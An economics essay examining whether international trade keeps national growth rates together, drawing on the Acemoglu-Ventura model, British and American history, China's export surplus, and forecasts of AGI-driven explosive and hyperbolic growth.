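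Acemoglu and Ventura wanted their model to explain why the gaps between countries' incomes changed little between 1960 and 1990, and they acknowledge that the gaps had widened in the century before. *14.452 Economic Growth*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Acemoglu 2016), treats which pattern to explain as a choice for the modeller. A model with permanently different growth rates fits the past 200 or 500 years, and one with similar growth rates fits the past 60 or so. The notes focus on the second kind because permanent differences arise easily in many models. Acemoglu and Ventura's model therefore shows that trade *can* keep growth rates together, but they were looking for a mechanism that would do so.

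### Equal growth rates, unequal economies

Suppose the model is right, and everyone does end up growing at the same rate. How large can the leader be by then?

Acemoglu and Ventura assume that every country is small, but their equations also hold for a large leader if its firms compete with one another and take prices as given. In the long run, a country's output relative to everyone else's is proportional to its investment efficiency, φ, raised to the power (σ − 1)/τ, which is about 5.3 when σ = 2.6 and τ = 0.3. If the leader doubles its investment efficiency, its relative output rises about 40-fold, so a leader that starts with 25% of world output ends up with 93%.

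The common growth rate follows from the fact that all shares must add up to 1. If households are equally patient everywhere, adding up the long-run shares and solving for ρ + x gives

ρ + x = [Σ μ × φ^((σ−1)/τ)]^(τ/(σ−1))

where Σ means adding up over all countries. In autarky a country has only its own products to work with, so the sum contains only its own term, and the formula gives the growth rate it would have alone. With trade, the sum also contains everyone else's terms, and none of them is negative. The common growth rate can therefore never be lower than the rate the leader, or any other country, would have in autarky.

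For example, if ρ is 2% and every economy grows at 3%, the return on investment is 5% everywhere. When the leader doubles its investment efficiency, its return jumps to 10%.

| | Before the change | Right after | Long run with trade | Long run in autarky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's growth | 3% | 8% | 5.8% | 5.7% |
| Growth of the rest of the world | 3% | 3% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| Leader's share of world output | 25% | 25% | 93% | – |

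The leader's growth slows from 8% to 5.8%, consistent with the informal argument, but growth in the rest of the world rises by more, from 3% to 5.8%. The leader couldn't have kept growing at 8% by refusing to trade, because without trade it would have grown at only 5.7% from the beginning.

The reason is that trade gives the leader a bonus that shrinks as the leader grows. At any moment, not just in the long run,

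return with trade = return in autarky × s^(−τ/(σ−1))

This closely resembles the Armington model's formula for real income, except that the bonus applies to growth. Trade raises the leader's return on investment by 30% at a 25% share, 14% at 50%, 2% at 90% and 0.2% at 99%. Falling export prices can take away this bonus, but they can't push the leader's return below its autarky level.

The rest of the world's bonus increases as its share of output shrinks. The bonus is about 5% when that share is 75%, 54% when it is 10%, and 137% when it is 1%. This eventually equalises the growth rates, once the rest of the world is so small relative to the leader that it gains enough from trading with the leader to make up for its less efficient investment.

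Naito (2021), in *Can the Optimal Tariff Be Zero for a Growing Large Country?*, finds something similar in a model where growth comes from research and the two countries can differ in size. Each country's long-run growth rate depends only on the share of revenue that comes from its home market. A tariff cut by either country increases trade and always raises their common growth rate.

The leader's final share of world output is very sensitive to σ. If the leader doubles its investment efficiency, its share ends up at 81% with σ = 2.1, the long-run estimate of Boehm and colleagues, but at 99.7% with σ = 4. Given the regression's margin of error alone, the share could be anywhere from 73% to more than 99.99%.

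The traded share matters just as much. At τ = 0.3, a leader with a quarter of world output would spend 22.5% of its income on imports, about twice the American figure for 2024. With τ lowered to 0.144 to match that figure, the same doubling takes the leader to 99.9% of world output. Acemoglu and Ventura are therefore right that a little trade is enough to equalise growth rates in the long run, but when countries trade less, the leader's share of world output must become larger before that happens.

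### A slow tie and a fast leader

At Acemoglu and Ventura's convergence speed of 1.1% a year, a country needs about 60 years to cover half the distance to its end point. An economy that grows at 30% a year doubles more than 20 times in that period.

Even in the example with ordinary growth rates, the leader takes about 43 years after doubling its investment efficiency to reach half of world output, and about 270 years to reach 90%. Hardly any policy or technology stays the same for that long.

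Explosive growth speeds up convergence, because the formula for its speed includes the growth rate. Suppose that the leader's investment efficiency rises 6.4-fold, which lifts its return from 5% to 32% and its growth from 3% to 30%. The rest of the world initially continues at 3%, and σ and τ are again 2.6 and 0.3. The model then gives the following path:

| Years from start | Leader's share | Growth of the leader's capital | Growth of the rest of the world's capital |
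|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 30% | 3% |
| 7 | 50% | 26.1% | 3.4% |
| 25 | 90% | 23.2% | 5.3% |
| 50 | 99% | 22.7% | 9.2% |
| Long run | 99.98% | 22.7% | 22.7% |

The leader passes 99% of world output while it is still growing more than twice as fast as the rest of the world. This would have taken 34 years if both sides had kept their initial growth rates, and the effect of prices on investment adds another 16. The two growth rates become equal in the long run, but by then the rest of the world produces about 1/6,600 of world output.

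(The later rows shouldn't be taken literally. In 50 years the leader's capital grows more than 100,000-fold, and shortages of energy or materials might well stop it before then.)

The model also leaves out investment across borders. Kleinman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Neoclassical Growth in an Interdependent World*, include it in a model where capital has diminishing returns, partly to study what would happen if China and the United States cut back trade and investment with each other. They find that free trade in goods alone makes countries converge faster than in autarky, because a country that makes more of its own product has to compete with foreign substitutes. Free movement of capital alone also speeds up convergence. But when both are free, convergence is slower than in autarky. Capital moves to wherever it earns most until returns are the same everywhere. After that, all countries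 accumulate wealth at the same rate, and the initial differences in wealth last forever.

This kind of equal growth differs from Acemoglu and Ventura's, and the prospects for those who start out behind are even worse. Savers in the rest of the world could benefit from the leader's growth by owning some of its factories, but if they own few at the start, nothing in the model increases their share later.

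### What breaks the tie

Several of the model's assumptions are essential to equal growth rates, and Acemoglu and Ventura are clear about most of them.

If buyers see different countries' products as nearly perfect substitutes, a country that produces more hardly has to lower its prices relative to its competitors'. If a large economy's output pushes down the world price of steel, for example, foreign steelmakers receive the same lower price. As products become closer substitutes (σ rises), the power (σ − 1)/τ grows without limit, and so does the effect of even a small advantage in investment efficiency. The same happens as countries trade less (τ approaches zero), because the return on investment then hardly depends on what imports cost.

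Trade can also equalise the prices of labour and capital across countries when they are able to make the same goods. A country that accumulates capital then moves workers out of clothing, say, and into chemicals or machinery, which use more capital per worker, and exports the products. It doesn't have to keep adding capital to the same industries, so its return on capital stays at the world level. If the country is large, its investment lowers the return everywhere, so the fall doesn't help other countries catch up. Much of the discussion in Ventura's survey is about the limits to this shift between industries. A country with vastly more capital per worker than the others may run out of more capital-intensive industries to move into.

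A less obvious assumption is that countries' characteristics never change. The leader in the examples improves its investment efficiency once and then stops. If it kept improving faster than the rest of the world, its share would have no fixed end point and would keep rising toward 100%. With a power of 5.3, a lead in efficiency that widened by 1% a year would eventually make the leader's odds grow by 5.3% a year. An economy in which AI improves AI seems more likely to keep widening its lead than to improve once and stop.

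Finally, trading economies can keep growing at different rates if the number of products a country makes grows in proportion to its income, because its prices then don't have to fall. The assumption that product numbers don't grow this way seems to be the one AGI would affect most.

### When workers can be built

Acemoglu and Ventura didn't simply assume that the number of products stays fixed. In an extended version of the model, firms in any country can introduce as many products as they like, but each product needs one worker to run its production. Competition among firms then leads to

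number of products = τ × income/(σ × cost of running one product)

When a country's income doubles, its wages double too, because the number of workers hasn't changed. Keeping a product in production then costs twice as much, so the country still makes the same number of different products. It uses its additional capital to make more of each, and their prices fall.

Labour scarcity therefore keeps growth rates together in this version. If AGI could do the workers' job, each kind of product would need a certain amount of computing hardware and machinery instead of a person. A country that doubled its capital could then make twice as many kinds of product and the same amount of each, so it could double its output without lowering its prices relative to other countries'.

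Suppose that all countries automate in this way, and that the leader again has twice the investment efficiency of the others. Its return on investment then stays twice as high as theirs forever, and its share of world output rises toward 100%. The gap in growth rates also widens, because a greater variety of parts makes investment more productive everywhere. With σ = 2.6 and τ = 0.3, each doubling of the number of products in the world raises all returns by 14%. For example, returns of 10% and 5% become 11.4% and 5.7% after one doubling.

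If only the leader automates, the rest of the world is in an even worse position. It still makes a fixed number of products, so its prices fall relative to the leader's as it builds up capital. The falling prices that were supposed to limit the leader's growth then limit the rest of the world's growth instead.

In a footnote, Acemoglu and Ventura considered a milder case, where the cost of running a product rises with wages, but less than proportionately. They note that a growing country's terms of trade would still worsen, but world growth would speed up over time and eventually become infinite. They say they tied the cost fully to wages "to preserve steady growth". This assumption is reasonable for a model of the twentieth century, but poor for judging explosive growth, because it rules out accelerating growth.

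The milder case may be the most realistic, since new products will probably always need something scarce, such as land, permits or customers' attention. If the cost of running a product rises only with the square root of wages, so it rises 41% when wages double, the power of 5.3 doubles to 10.7. A leader that starts with a 25% share and doubles its investment efficiency would then have to reach about 99.8% of world output, instead of 93%, before the others grew as fast as it did.

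In some models, growth rates stay equal even though the number of products keeps growing. In *Trade, Growth, and Product Innovation* (2024), firms invest in new products and earn part of their profits abroad, which links the returns on research in different countries. On the model's balanced growth path, where each country grows at a constant rate, all countries must grow at the same rate. But a leader whose share of world output keeps rising is not on that path. To show that trade would stop such a leader, one would also have to show that the economy returns to the path after the leader has pulled away, and before the leader makes up nearly all of world output.

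## What happened when single economies pulled ahead in the past?

Britain pulled ahead of the rest of the world during the Industrial Revolution, and the United States did so on a larger scale before 1950. People often use the British case to picture what AI might do. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026) raises the possibility that AI will set a few countries apart as industrialisation did. Forethought estimates that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar increase would bring the United States to about 70% of world output.

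The usual source for such shares is Angus Maddison's *The World Economy* (2003), which has these figures, in percent of world output:

| Year | Britain | United States | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 24.9 |
| 1700 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 22.3 |
| 1820 | 5.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 32.9 |
| 1870 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 2.3 | 17.1 |
| 1913 | 8.2 | 18.9 | 2.6 | 8.8 |
| 1950 | 6.5 | 27.3 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
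| 1973 | 4.2 | 22.1 | 7.8 | 4.6 |
| 2001 | 3.2 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Britain's share of world output grew eightfold from 1500 to 1870, but that period starts long before the Industrial Revolution. The share roughly tripled from 1700 to 1870 and less than doubled from 1820 to 1870.

How far the British precedent might take the United States depends heavily on the starting date. An economy with 25% of world output can't multiply its share by eight, but it can multiply its odds (its output divided by the rest of the world's) by eight, which gives a share of 73%, close to Forethought's figure. Britain's odds rose 3.3-fold from 1700 to 1870, but only 1.8-fold from 1820 to 1870. The same increases would raise the US share from 25% to about 52% and 38%, respectively.

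None of these numbers is very solid. Broadberry, in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, warns that Maddison's figures for before 1870 contain many "controlled conjectures". Maddison also valued all output at one set of international prices from 1990, not at the market prices of the day. His shares therefore track the quantity of goods and services and don't reflect any loss from falling export prices.

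Britain and America both pulled ahead slowly. Britain's output grew about 0.7% a year faster than the rest of the world's between 1700 and 1870, and America's about 2.3% a year faster between 1820 and 1950. Much of this came from population growth. By Maddison's figures, Britain's rising share of the world's population accounts for about half of the increase in its share of output, and America's for about two thirds. AGI would also let an economy grow by adding workers, though it could add them much faster.

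### Who gained from cheap cotton?

During Britain's textile boom, the price of its textile exports fell because it got better at making them. According to *The Industrial Revolution in General Equilibrium* (Harley, 2019), a standard piece of printing calico cost about a fifth as much in the late 1820s as in the early 1780s, relative to other goods. Britain's overall terms of trade fell by nearly half between 1800 and 1850.

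Between 1815 and 1840, output and exports of cotton textiles grew more than fivefold, while their price halved relative to import prices. Five times as much cloth therefore bought only about two and a half times as many imports. If the lower price alone explained the growth in exports, the elasticity would be about 2.3, close to the long-run value of 2.1 estimated from modern tariff changes. But foreign populations and incomes were growing too, so the response to price alone was probably weaker.

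Harley argues that foreigners received nearly all the benefit of Britain's cloth exports. Britain had a near-monopoly on machine-made textiles, but its mills competed with one another, so prices fell as costs fell. The industry could also expand without using up anything scarce. Workers and investors earned about as much in export mills as in other British industries, so selling more cloth abroad added little to British incomes. Britons did gain from the cheaper cloth they bought themselves.

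Restricting exports would have kept more of the gain at home, and Britain may have done this by accident. Its Corn Laws limited grain imports until 1846, which left foreigners with less British money to spend on British goods. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey suggested that repealing the laws therefore benefited the rest of the world at Britain's expense. Harley doubts that the effect was large, because the laws probably reduced mainly those exports in which Britain had many competitors.

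British cotton is good evidence that trade shares the gains from growth, but weaker evidence that falling export prices stop a leading economy from outgrowing the rest. Britain's terms of trade halved in fifty years, a fall of a little over 1% a year. If exports were worth about 15% of British income, this reduced real income growth by around 0.2 percentage points a year. Britain's terms of trade also began to improve in the mid-1850s, while its economy was still in the lead.

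### Britain without trade

*Made in America?* (Clark, O'Rourke and Taylor, 2008) estimates how much Britain would have grown without trade if France had won the wars between them and closed the seas to British merchants. Its model has eight industries and divides the world into Britain, North America and everywhere else. The paper simulates isolation by removing 95% of the land, labour and capital of the other two regions. In that simulation, British income per person rises by only 5% between the 1760s and the 1850s, compared with an actual rise of 45%.

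The 5% figure compares a Britain that trades in the 1760s with one that is isolated in the 1850s. Isolation in the 1760s would already have lowered income by 3% to 4%, so a Britain that never traded would have grown by about 9% over the period. This still means that about three quarters of the growth in income per person depended on increasing gains from trade.

In a later paper, Clark, O'Rourke and Taylor (2014), in *The Growing Dependence of Britain on Trade during the Industrial Revolution*, looked for the reason. They started with the economy of the 1760s and gave it the technology of the 1850s, the workers and capital of the 1850s, or both. Each time, they calculated how much income per person would fall if Britain lost its trade:

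| Economy | Loss from isolation |
|---|---|
| Britain in the 1760s | 3.3% |
| With the technology of the 1850s | 9.4% |
| With the workers and capital of the 1850s | 18.3% |
| With both | about one third |

Technology made Britain more dependent on trade because it improved unevenly. British mills became far better than foreign ones, while British farms improved much less, so exchanging cloth for food became more worthwhile. Population growth had a larger effect. Britain had more and more people on the same amount of land and needed foreign farms to feed them. Harley and Crafts (2000), in *Simulating the Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution*, also emphasise food imports. Harley explains that cotton prices fell so far that the new textile exports couldn't pay for all the food, so industries with little new technology also had to export more.

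Britain's shortage of land is a problem for the simple view that an economy needs trade less as it grows. An economy growing 30% a year could make up even a one-time 27% drop in income, Clark and colleagues' main estimate for Britain in the 1850s, in only about 13 months. But if the leader runs short of some fixed resource, as Britain did of land, the loss grows each time the economy doubles. How serious this is depends on whether the leader can find a substitute. Britain had a tiny fraction of the world's farmland and could not have found one quickly.

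Other economic historians have found much smaller losses. In 2004, Harley estimated that self-sufficiency would have cost Britain only about 6% of its national income in 1860. Clark and colleagues get a similar figure, 6.7%, if they raise σ from 2 to 20 in the large part of the economy outside textiles, metals, coal and farming. This assumes that foreign goods could easily replace British ones there, which they reasonably dismiss as unrealistic. With other generous assumptions about substitution, the loss is still 15% to 20%.

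The loss is also much smaller if only some partners disappear. Without trade with North America, British income in the 1850s would have been only 1.6% to 3.6% lower, because India, Egypt and Brazil could have supplied more cotton. If Britain had traded only with North America, its income would have been a little over 10% lower. Together, these losses are about half of the 27% from losing all partners, because partners can stand in for one another. A leading economy would therefore lose much more from a united embargo than from a dispute with any single country.

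All of these estimates treat British inventions as fixed. Clark and colleagues calculated in their earlier paper that isolation would have made the cotton industry almost three fifths smaller. Because productivity was rising faster in cotton than in other industries, that shrinkage alone would have lowered productivity growth by 0.11 percentage points a year, more than a quarter of the total. Mill owners with fewer customers might also have had less reason to improve their machines. McCloskey and Joel Mokyr reply that causation ran mostly the other way, from inventions to exports, and a model that holds inventions fixed can't settle that dispute.

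Britain lost its lead because other countries caught up, not because it ran out of customers. In *British Economic Growth and Development*, Broadberry points to other countries adopting British methods by the late nineteenth century. He thinks the United States and Germany overtook Britain more because workers left their farms for more productive jobs. He also finds that British income per person grew by only 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870. That slow growth gave other countries plenty of time to catch up.

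### The American peak

The United States reached a larger share of world output than Britain ever did, and it depended much less on trade. Exports were only a few percent of its output for most of its rise, and from the Civil War to the First World War it taxed many imports at 40% or more. It received British savings, European technology and tens of millions of immigrants, but it also had a huge home market and plenty of land, coal and oil. The American case suggests that a large economy can keep outgrowing the rest of the world without exporting much of what it makes.

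Apart from a higher point during the Second World War, the American share of world output peaked at around 27% in the middle of the twentieth century, according to Maddison's figures. The share was larger at market exchange rates, which give less weight to cheap services in poor countries, and by that measure it was still about 40% in 1960, according to World Bank figures.

The United States lost ground to the rest of the world from 1950 to 1973 even though its own growth sped up. American output grew by about 3.9% a year, up from 2.8% a year from 1913 to 1950. Output in the rest of the world grew by about 5.2% a year, as Europe and Japan rebuilt their economies and adopted American methods.

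### Changing one cause at a time

Trade might have helped the others to catch up by opening markets to them, or they might simply have become more productive. Huang and colleagues tried to separate these causes for the years from 1960 to 2020. They used the Armington model with data on the output, population and trade of 75 countries, and proceeded in three steps:

1. For each year, they calculated how productive each country must have been, and how high the barriers between each pair of countries must have been, for the model to reproduce the actual data.
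2. They then fixed everything at its 2020 level.
3. Finally, they let one cause at a time follow its actual history, and checked whether the American share of world output moved as it really had.

| What follows its actual history | What happens to the American share |
|---|---|
| American productivity | Matches the data back to the late 1980s |
| Productivity in every country | Matches the data closely from 1960 to 2020 |
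| Productivity and trade barriers in every country | Still close, but somewhat too high in the early years |
| Trade barriers alone | Higher in most earlier years than in 2020 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the fall in the American share was largely due to other countries' productivity catching up, first in Western Europe and Japan and later in China and other emerging economies. (They measure productivity relative to the average country, so American productivity could rise in absolute terms and still count as falling behind.)

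Lower trade barriers also reduced the American share, but by less. The United States already had good access to foreign markets in 1960, and other countries' access improved more after that. Their goods became cheaper relative to American ones, so buyers switched to them, and American wages fell relative to foreign wages. The purchasing power of American wages did not fall, because imports became cheaper.

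Price competition was a minor part of China's effect as well. China's growth reduced the American share of the world economy mostly by making that economy larger. A country's share falls in the same way whenever another country grows faster, even if the two never trade.

The benefits that spread through prices were small. In the model, China's rise increased American real income by less than 0.2%, and Japan's by less than 0.1%. No other country gained much more than 1% from all of China's productivity growth since 1960. In the frictionless examples above, by contrast, a fast-growing leader eventually more than doubles the rest of the world's real growth. Trade barriers seem to block most of this benefit, at least while the fast grower produces well under a quarter of world output and its customers have other suppliers.

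These results are evidence against the idea that falling export prices kept countries' growth rates together after 1960. They do not show that trade mattered little, because the method treats each country's productivity as given. If Japanese and Chinese firms learned from foreign customers, imported machines or foreign investors, then some of what counts as a productivity effect in the model was due to trade.

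Japan's later slowdown looks even less like an effect of limited markets. In Huang and colleagues' estimates, Japanese productivity briefly overtook American productivity in the early 1990s and then fell back. By 2020, Japan's share of world output was only slightly higher than in 1960. American openness to Japanese goods peaked in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when Americans argued most about Japanese competition, and declined only from the late 1990s. Japan's growth had collapsed by then, along with its share and property prices. (Their measure of openness covers anything that affects how much two countries buy from each other, including changes in taste, so it isn't a pure measure of protectionism.)

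### Fast growth without falling prices

The countries that grew fastest did not generally have the largest declines in their terms of trade, as Acemoglu and Ventura also found. Ourens finds a correlation of only −0.07 between countries' growth relative to the United States and changes in their terms of trade from 1965 to 2000. Without the countries that mainly export farm products, the correlation is −0.20, which is still weak.

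Paul Krugman described a related pattern in 1989. Economists often estimate the *income elasticity* of a country's exports, which is the percentage by which foreigners buy more of them when foreign incomes rise by 1% and prices stay the same. They do the same for its imports. If trade is to stay balanced without any change in relative prices, then

country's growth ÷ foreign growth = income elasticity of its exports ÷ income elasticity of its imports

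When Krugman plotted one side of the equation against the other for a number of countries, they lay close to a 45-degree line, though there is no obvious reason why the equation should hold. He called this the *45-degree rule*. Hendrik Houthakker and Stephen Magee published estimates in 1969 that put Japan's income elasticities at about 3.6 for exports and 1.2 for imports, so Japan could grow about three times as fast as its customers without lowering its prices. Britain's were about 0.9 and 1.7, so it could grow only about half as fast as its customers.

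One explanation is that demand determines growth. The British economist Anthony Thirlwall argued in 1979 that a country can't go on importing more than its exports pay for, so its growth has to adjust to what foreigners want to buy. His argument is probably the most rigorous version of the claim that trade ties an economy to the world's growth rate. On this account, Japan outgrew Britain because, through luck or skill, it made more of the things that the world increasingly wanted.

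Krugman thought the causation ran the other way. Long-run differences in growth come mainly from productivity, and he saw no plausible way for foreign demand to determine how fast a country's productivity grows. He explained Japan's steady export prices by arguing that a growing country keeps adding new kinds of exports, and this also accounts for the rule. An economist who counts all these goods as one product will see exports rise quickly while prices hold steady, and will conclude that foreigners especially like that country's goods.

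Joseph Gagnon, then at the Federal Reserve, tested this on American imports from different countries. If Krugman was right, Americans should buy more from a country as its economy grows, even if its prices and American incomes stay the same. Gagnon found strong support for this. The test doesn't completely rule out Thirlwall's explanation, since success in exporting could also make the country's economy grow.

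David Hummels and Peter Klenow (2005) compared the exports of large and small economies in about 5,000 product categories. They found that about 60% of the extra exports of larger economies come from a wider range of goods, a figure Ourens also reports. In the basic Armington model, this share would be zero and larger exporters would charge lower prices, but Hummels and Klenow did not find lower prices. Rich countries charged slightly more within the same category, which suggests better quality. At σ = 2, new goods on this scale would let the leader in the earlier examples reach 99% of world output in about 30 years instead of 42.

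However, Japan and other fast growers may have found it easier to expand their exports than an economy already at the frontier would. Japan moved into steel, ships, cars and televisions, for which other countries had already created large markets. Its firms could grow by taking customers from American and European firms. An economy that already makes most of the world's goods has few such markets left to enter, so it would have to invent products that people want as much as the existing ones. AGI might make this easy, but Japan's exports are poor evidence that it would.

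### Is China too big to grow by exporting?

China now provides a test on a larger scale. Its goods trade surplus reached about $1.2 trillion in 2025, or roughly 6% of its output. According to China's official statistics, rising net exports (exports minus imports) provided about a third of that year's 5% growth. Its exports have also become cheaper. The IMF attributes this to lower inflation in China than in its trading partners, and considers it one reason Chinese exports have been so strong.

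The IMF's warning that China is too big to get much more growth from exports makes most sense as a warning about its trade surplus. If net exports kept providing a third of China's 5% annual growth for another ten years, while the rest of the world grew at 2.6% and relative prices stayed the same, China's surplus would rise from 6% to about 17% of its output. The rest of the world's trade deficit with China would rise from 1.3% to 4.7% of its own output. Other countries would have to borrow or sell assets to pay for that deficit, and many of their factories would lose business.

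Their governments are unlikely to accept this. American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145% in April 2025 before the two governments agreed to lower them. The European Union had imposed extra duties on Chinese electric cars in 2024, and Mexico introduced tariffs of up to 50% on many goods from China and other Asian countries in January 2026. So far, such measures have redirected Chinese exports more than they have reduced them. Exports to the United States fell by about a fifth in 2025, but total exports rose by more than 5%. If enough countries raise tariffs together, redirecting exports will stop working, just as Britain in the 1850s could have replaced its trade with North America but not its trade with every country at once.

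None of this limits how much China can produce or how much it can export to pay for imports. If China bought as much from abroad as it sold, its customers would earn the money to pay for Chinese goods, and trade in both directions could keep growing.

China also has plenty of room to consume more at home, as the IMF recommends. Chinese households consume only about 40% of the country's output, compared with nearly 70% in the United States. If their share rose by 6 percentage points, the extra consumption would equal the entire trade surplus. The factories could keep producing, although many would have to make different things, and some workers would have to move from industry to services.

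Domestic demand can replace exports, but the change is difficult, mainly for political reasons. To spend more, households would need a larger share of national income, or better pensions and health care so that they could save less. Either would leave less money for companies and local governments to invest. A government can also manage the change badly. After the yen rose sharply in 1985, Japan's government tried to replace foreign demand with domestic demand, partly through low interest rates. Many economists think this fed the boom in property and share prices that collapsed around 1990.

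Prices help show which kind of limit an economy has reached. If it lacks customers, factories sit idle and prices fall, as in many Chinese industries, and more spending at home solves the problem. If it lacks something it needs for production, that thing becomes expensive, and more spending at home makes the shortage worse. In Clark and colleagues' model of Britain in the 1850s, losing trade with the world outside North America more than doubles land rents and cuts wages and profits by over a fifth.

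A leader with AGI could probably avoid a shortage of customers by using its extra output to build more power plants, factories and robots, as long as these kept earning a good return. China's example suggests that a leader might fail to do this for political reasons, but not that its size would prevent it.

### Beyond the historical record

China grew by nearly 10% a year for about three decades after 1978, the fastest sustained growth of any very large economy. That is only a third of a 30% growth rate, and China started out poor, with a great deal of foreign technology to copy. Britain and the United States grew much more slowly while they led the world in technology, and no economy at the technological frontier has grown nearly as fast as China did.

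Leaders' shares of world output have also stayed well below one half. The highest figure in Maddison's data is China's 33% in 1820, but China had more than a third of the world's people and was not pulling ahead. In 1950, the rest of the world produced more than two and a half times as much as the United States. Every past leader could therefore draw on an outside economy larger than its own for customers, materials and ideas. There is no historical evidence of how much a shortage of these would hold back a leader several times larger than the rest of the world combined.

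The other countries also had decades to respond. Huang and colleagues estimate that Japan took about thirty years from 1960 to reach American productivity. With a steady 27-point lead in growth, the leader in the earlier example passes 99% in 21 years. The kind of catch-up that ended the British and American leads would therefore come too late unless it also became much faster.

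## What changes if larger economies grow faster?

In the examples so far, the leader outgrows the others because it has better technology or invests more efficiently, not because it is larger. If size itself made an economy grow faster, a large economy could pull ahead of smaller ones with the same technology, and its advantage would increase as it grew. Some economists and forecasters think AGI would make growth work this way.

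### Why AGI might speed up growth

Today, an economy can use its output to build more machines, but not more workers. Each extra machine adds less when there are no extra workers to run it, so lasting growth depends on making each worker more productive. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) puts this growth at about 2% a year in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution. AGI would remove the shortage of workers, because output would go into building machines that can do any job. Those machines would produce more output, which would go into building more machines.

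How fast the economy then grows depends on what happens to the machines:

1. Suppose they replace all workers but never improve. Output is then proportional to the number of machines. If each machine adds half a new machine a year, the economy grows by 50% a year, whatever its size.
2. Suppose they also get better at a steady pace. Each machine then builds more new machines every year, so the growth rate itself keeps rising. This is superexponential growth.
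3. Suppose they also do the research that improves them. A larger economy can then do more research, so its growth rate rises with its output. Growth can become *hyperbolic*, which means that the formula for output reaches infinity on a finite date.

A larger economy grows faster only if its size leads it to discover more and other economies can't fully use its discoveries. If machines improve at the same pace everywhere, two economies with the same machines grow at the same rate, even if one is ten times as large.

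Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, which could cancel the effect. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, derive a condition for hyperbolic growth:

β + r > 1

Here β is the percentage by which output rises when an economy has 1% more machines, and r is the percentage by which productivity eventually rises when it does 1% more research. They take r to be 0.32, based on an estimate for the American economy, so β has to be above 0.68. With AGI, β would probably be close to 1, because twice as many factories with twice as many robots can make about twice as much. Land and raw materials would lower β only a little, because natural resources earn less than 5% of income, as Trammell and Korinek note.

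Growth could become explosive even without new inventions. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that an AI system able to do one person's work might cost about $15,000. At that price, growth would exceed 30% a year if the economy invested at least a fifth of its output.

No economy will produce an infinite amount, so hyperbolic growth can only describe a limited period. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can reach infinity on a finite date only if the time taken by each round of improvement keeps shrinking toward zero. Ord writes about AI that improves AI, but the point applies at least as well to factories that build factories, since construction takes time. Growth can also be superexponential without reaching infinity on a finite date. In Ord's main example, the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of what has already been achieved.

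### How likely is explosive growth?

Most economists don't expect larger economies to grow faster, even if AI advances quickly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, forecasters with excellent track records and the general public. The median forecast in every group was for the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Economists gave a 14% chance to a rapid scenario in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for growth in 2050 was 3.5%.

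A summary of the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives the economists' 80% range for growth in the rapid scenario as 1% to 7%. They doubted growth would be higher partly because of slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, and the lack of precedent for sustained double-digit growth in a developed economy.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, are very optimistic about what AI will be able to do, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4–5% is a more reasonable expectation. People who work on AI often expect much more. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying AI could push growth to 10–15%, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner as saying it could reach 30% or more within a decade.

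The main theoretical reason for doubt is *weak links*, essential tasks that machines can't yet do, which limit total output however cheap everything else becomes. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of these tasks. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), one of Jones's illustrative calculations finds that output would rise by just 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour. Spread over ten years, that would add about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth. History is another reason for doubt, since American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and neither electricity nor computers changed that rate for long.

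Other calculations give very different results. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy in which AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. Output approaches infinity within six years. In the extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15%. Erdil and Besiroglu think the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century are about even.

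These views conflict less than they appear to, because many of the sceptics are talking about the next decade or two and about an economy that still needs people. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models how weak links slow growth. If automation continues as in the past, growth in the model reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If automation spreads through the whole economy as fast as it has through the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, once the last weak links are gone. AGI, as defined here, would leave hardly any weak links. Weak links are therefore a good reason to expect explosive growth later than many AI researchers do, but a weaker reason to think it will never come. Shortages of energy, chips and building sites are a more lasting concern, since AGI would not remove them at once.

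### How a lead in size becomes a lead in growth

Tom Davidson's argument in Forethought's article starts with countries that neither trade nor copy one another. Each follows the same hyperbolic formula:

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − k × Y0 × t)

Y0 is the country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k measures how strongly output feeds back into growth. The growth rate is k times current output, so a country that is twice as large grows twice as fast.

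Suppose the leader starts with 60 units of output and grows by 3% a year. If the rest of the world starts with 40 units and acts as a single economy, it grows by 2% a year.

| Years from start | Leader's output | Leader's growth | Output of the rest of the world | Growth of the rest of the world | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 3% | 40 | 2% | 60% |
| 25 | 240 | 12% | 80 | 4% | 75% |
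| 30 | 600 | 30% | 100 | 5% | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 300% | 118 | 6% | 98% |

The argument also works without such extreme growth rates. If one country's output is 50% larger than another's and both grow by 3% a year, the larger one is about 14 years ahead. As long as both follow the same path, it stays 14 years ahead. But once both double their output every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, so the larger country produces 128 times as much.

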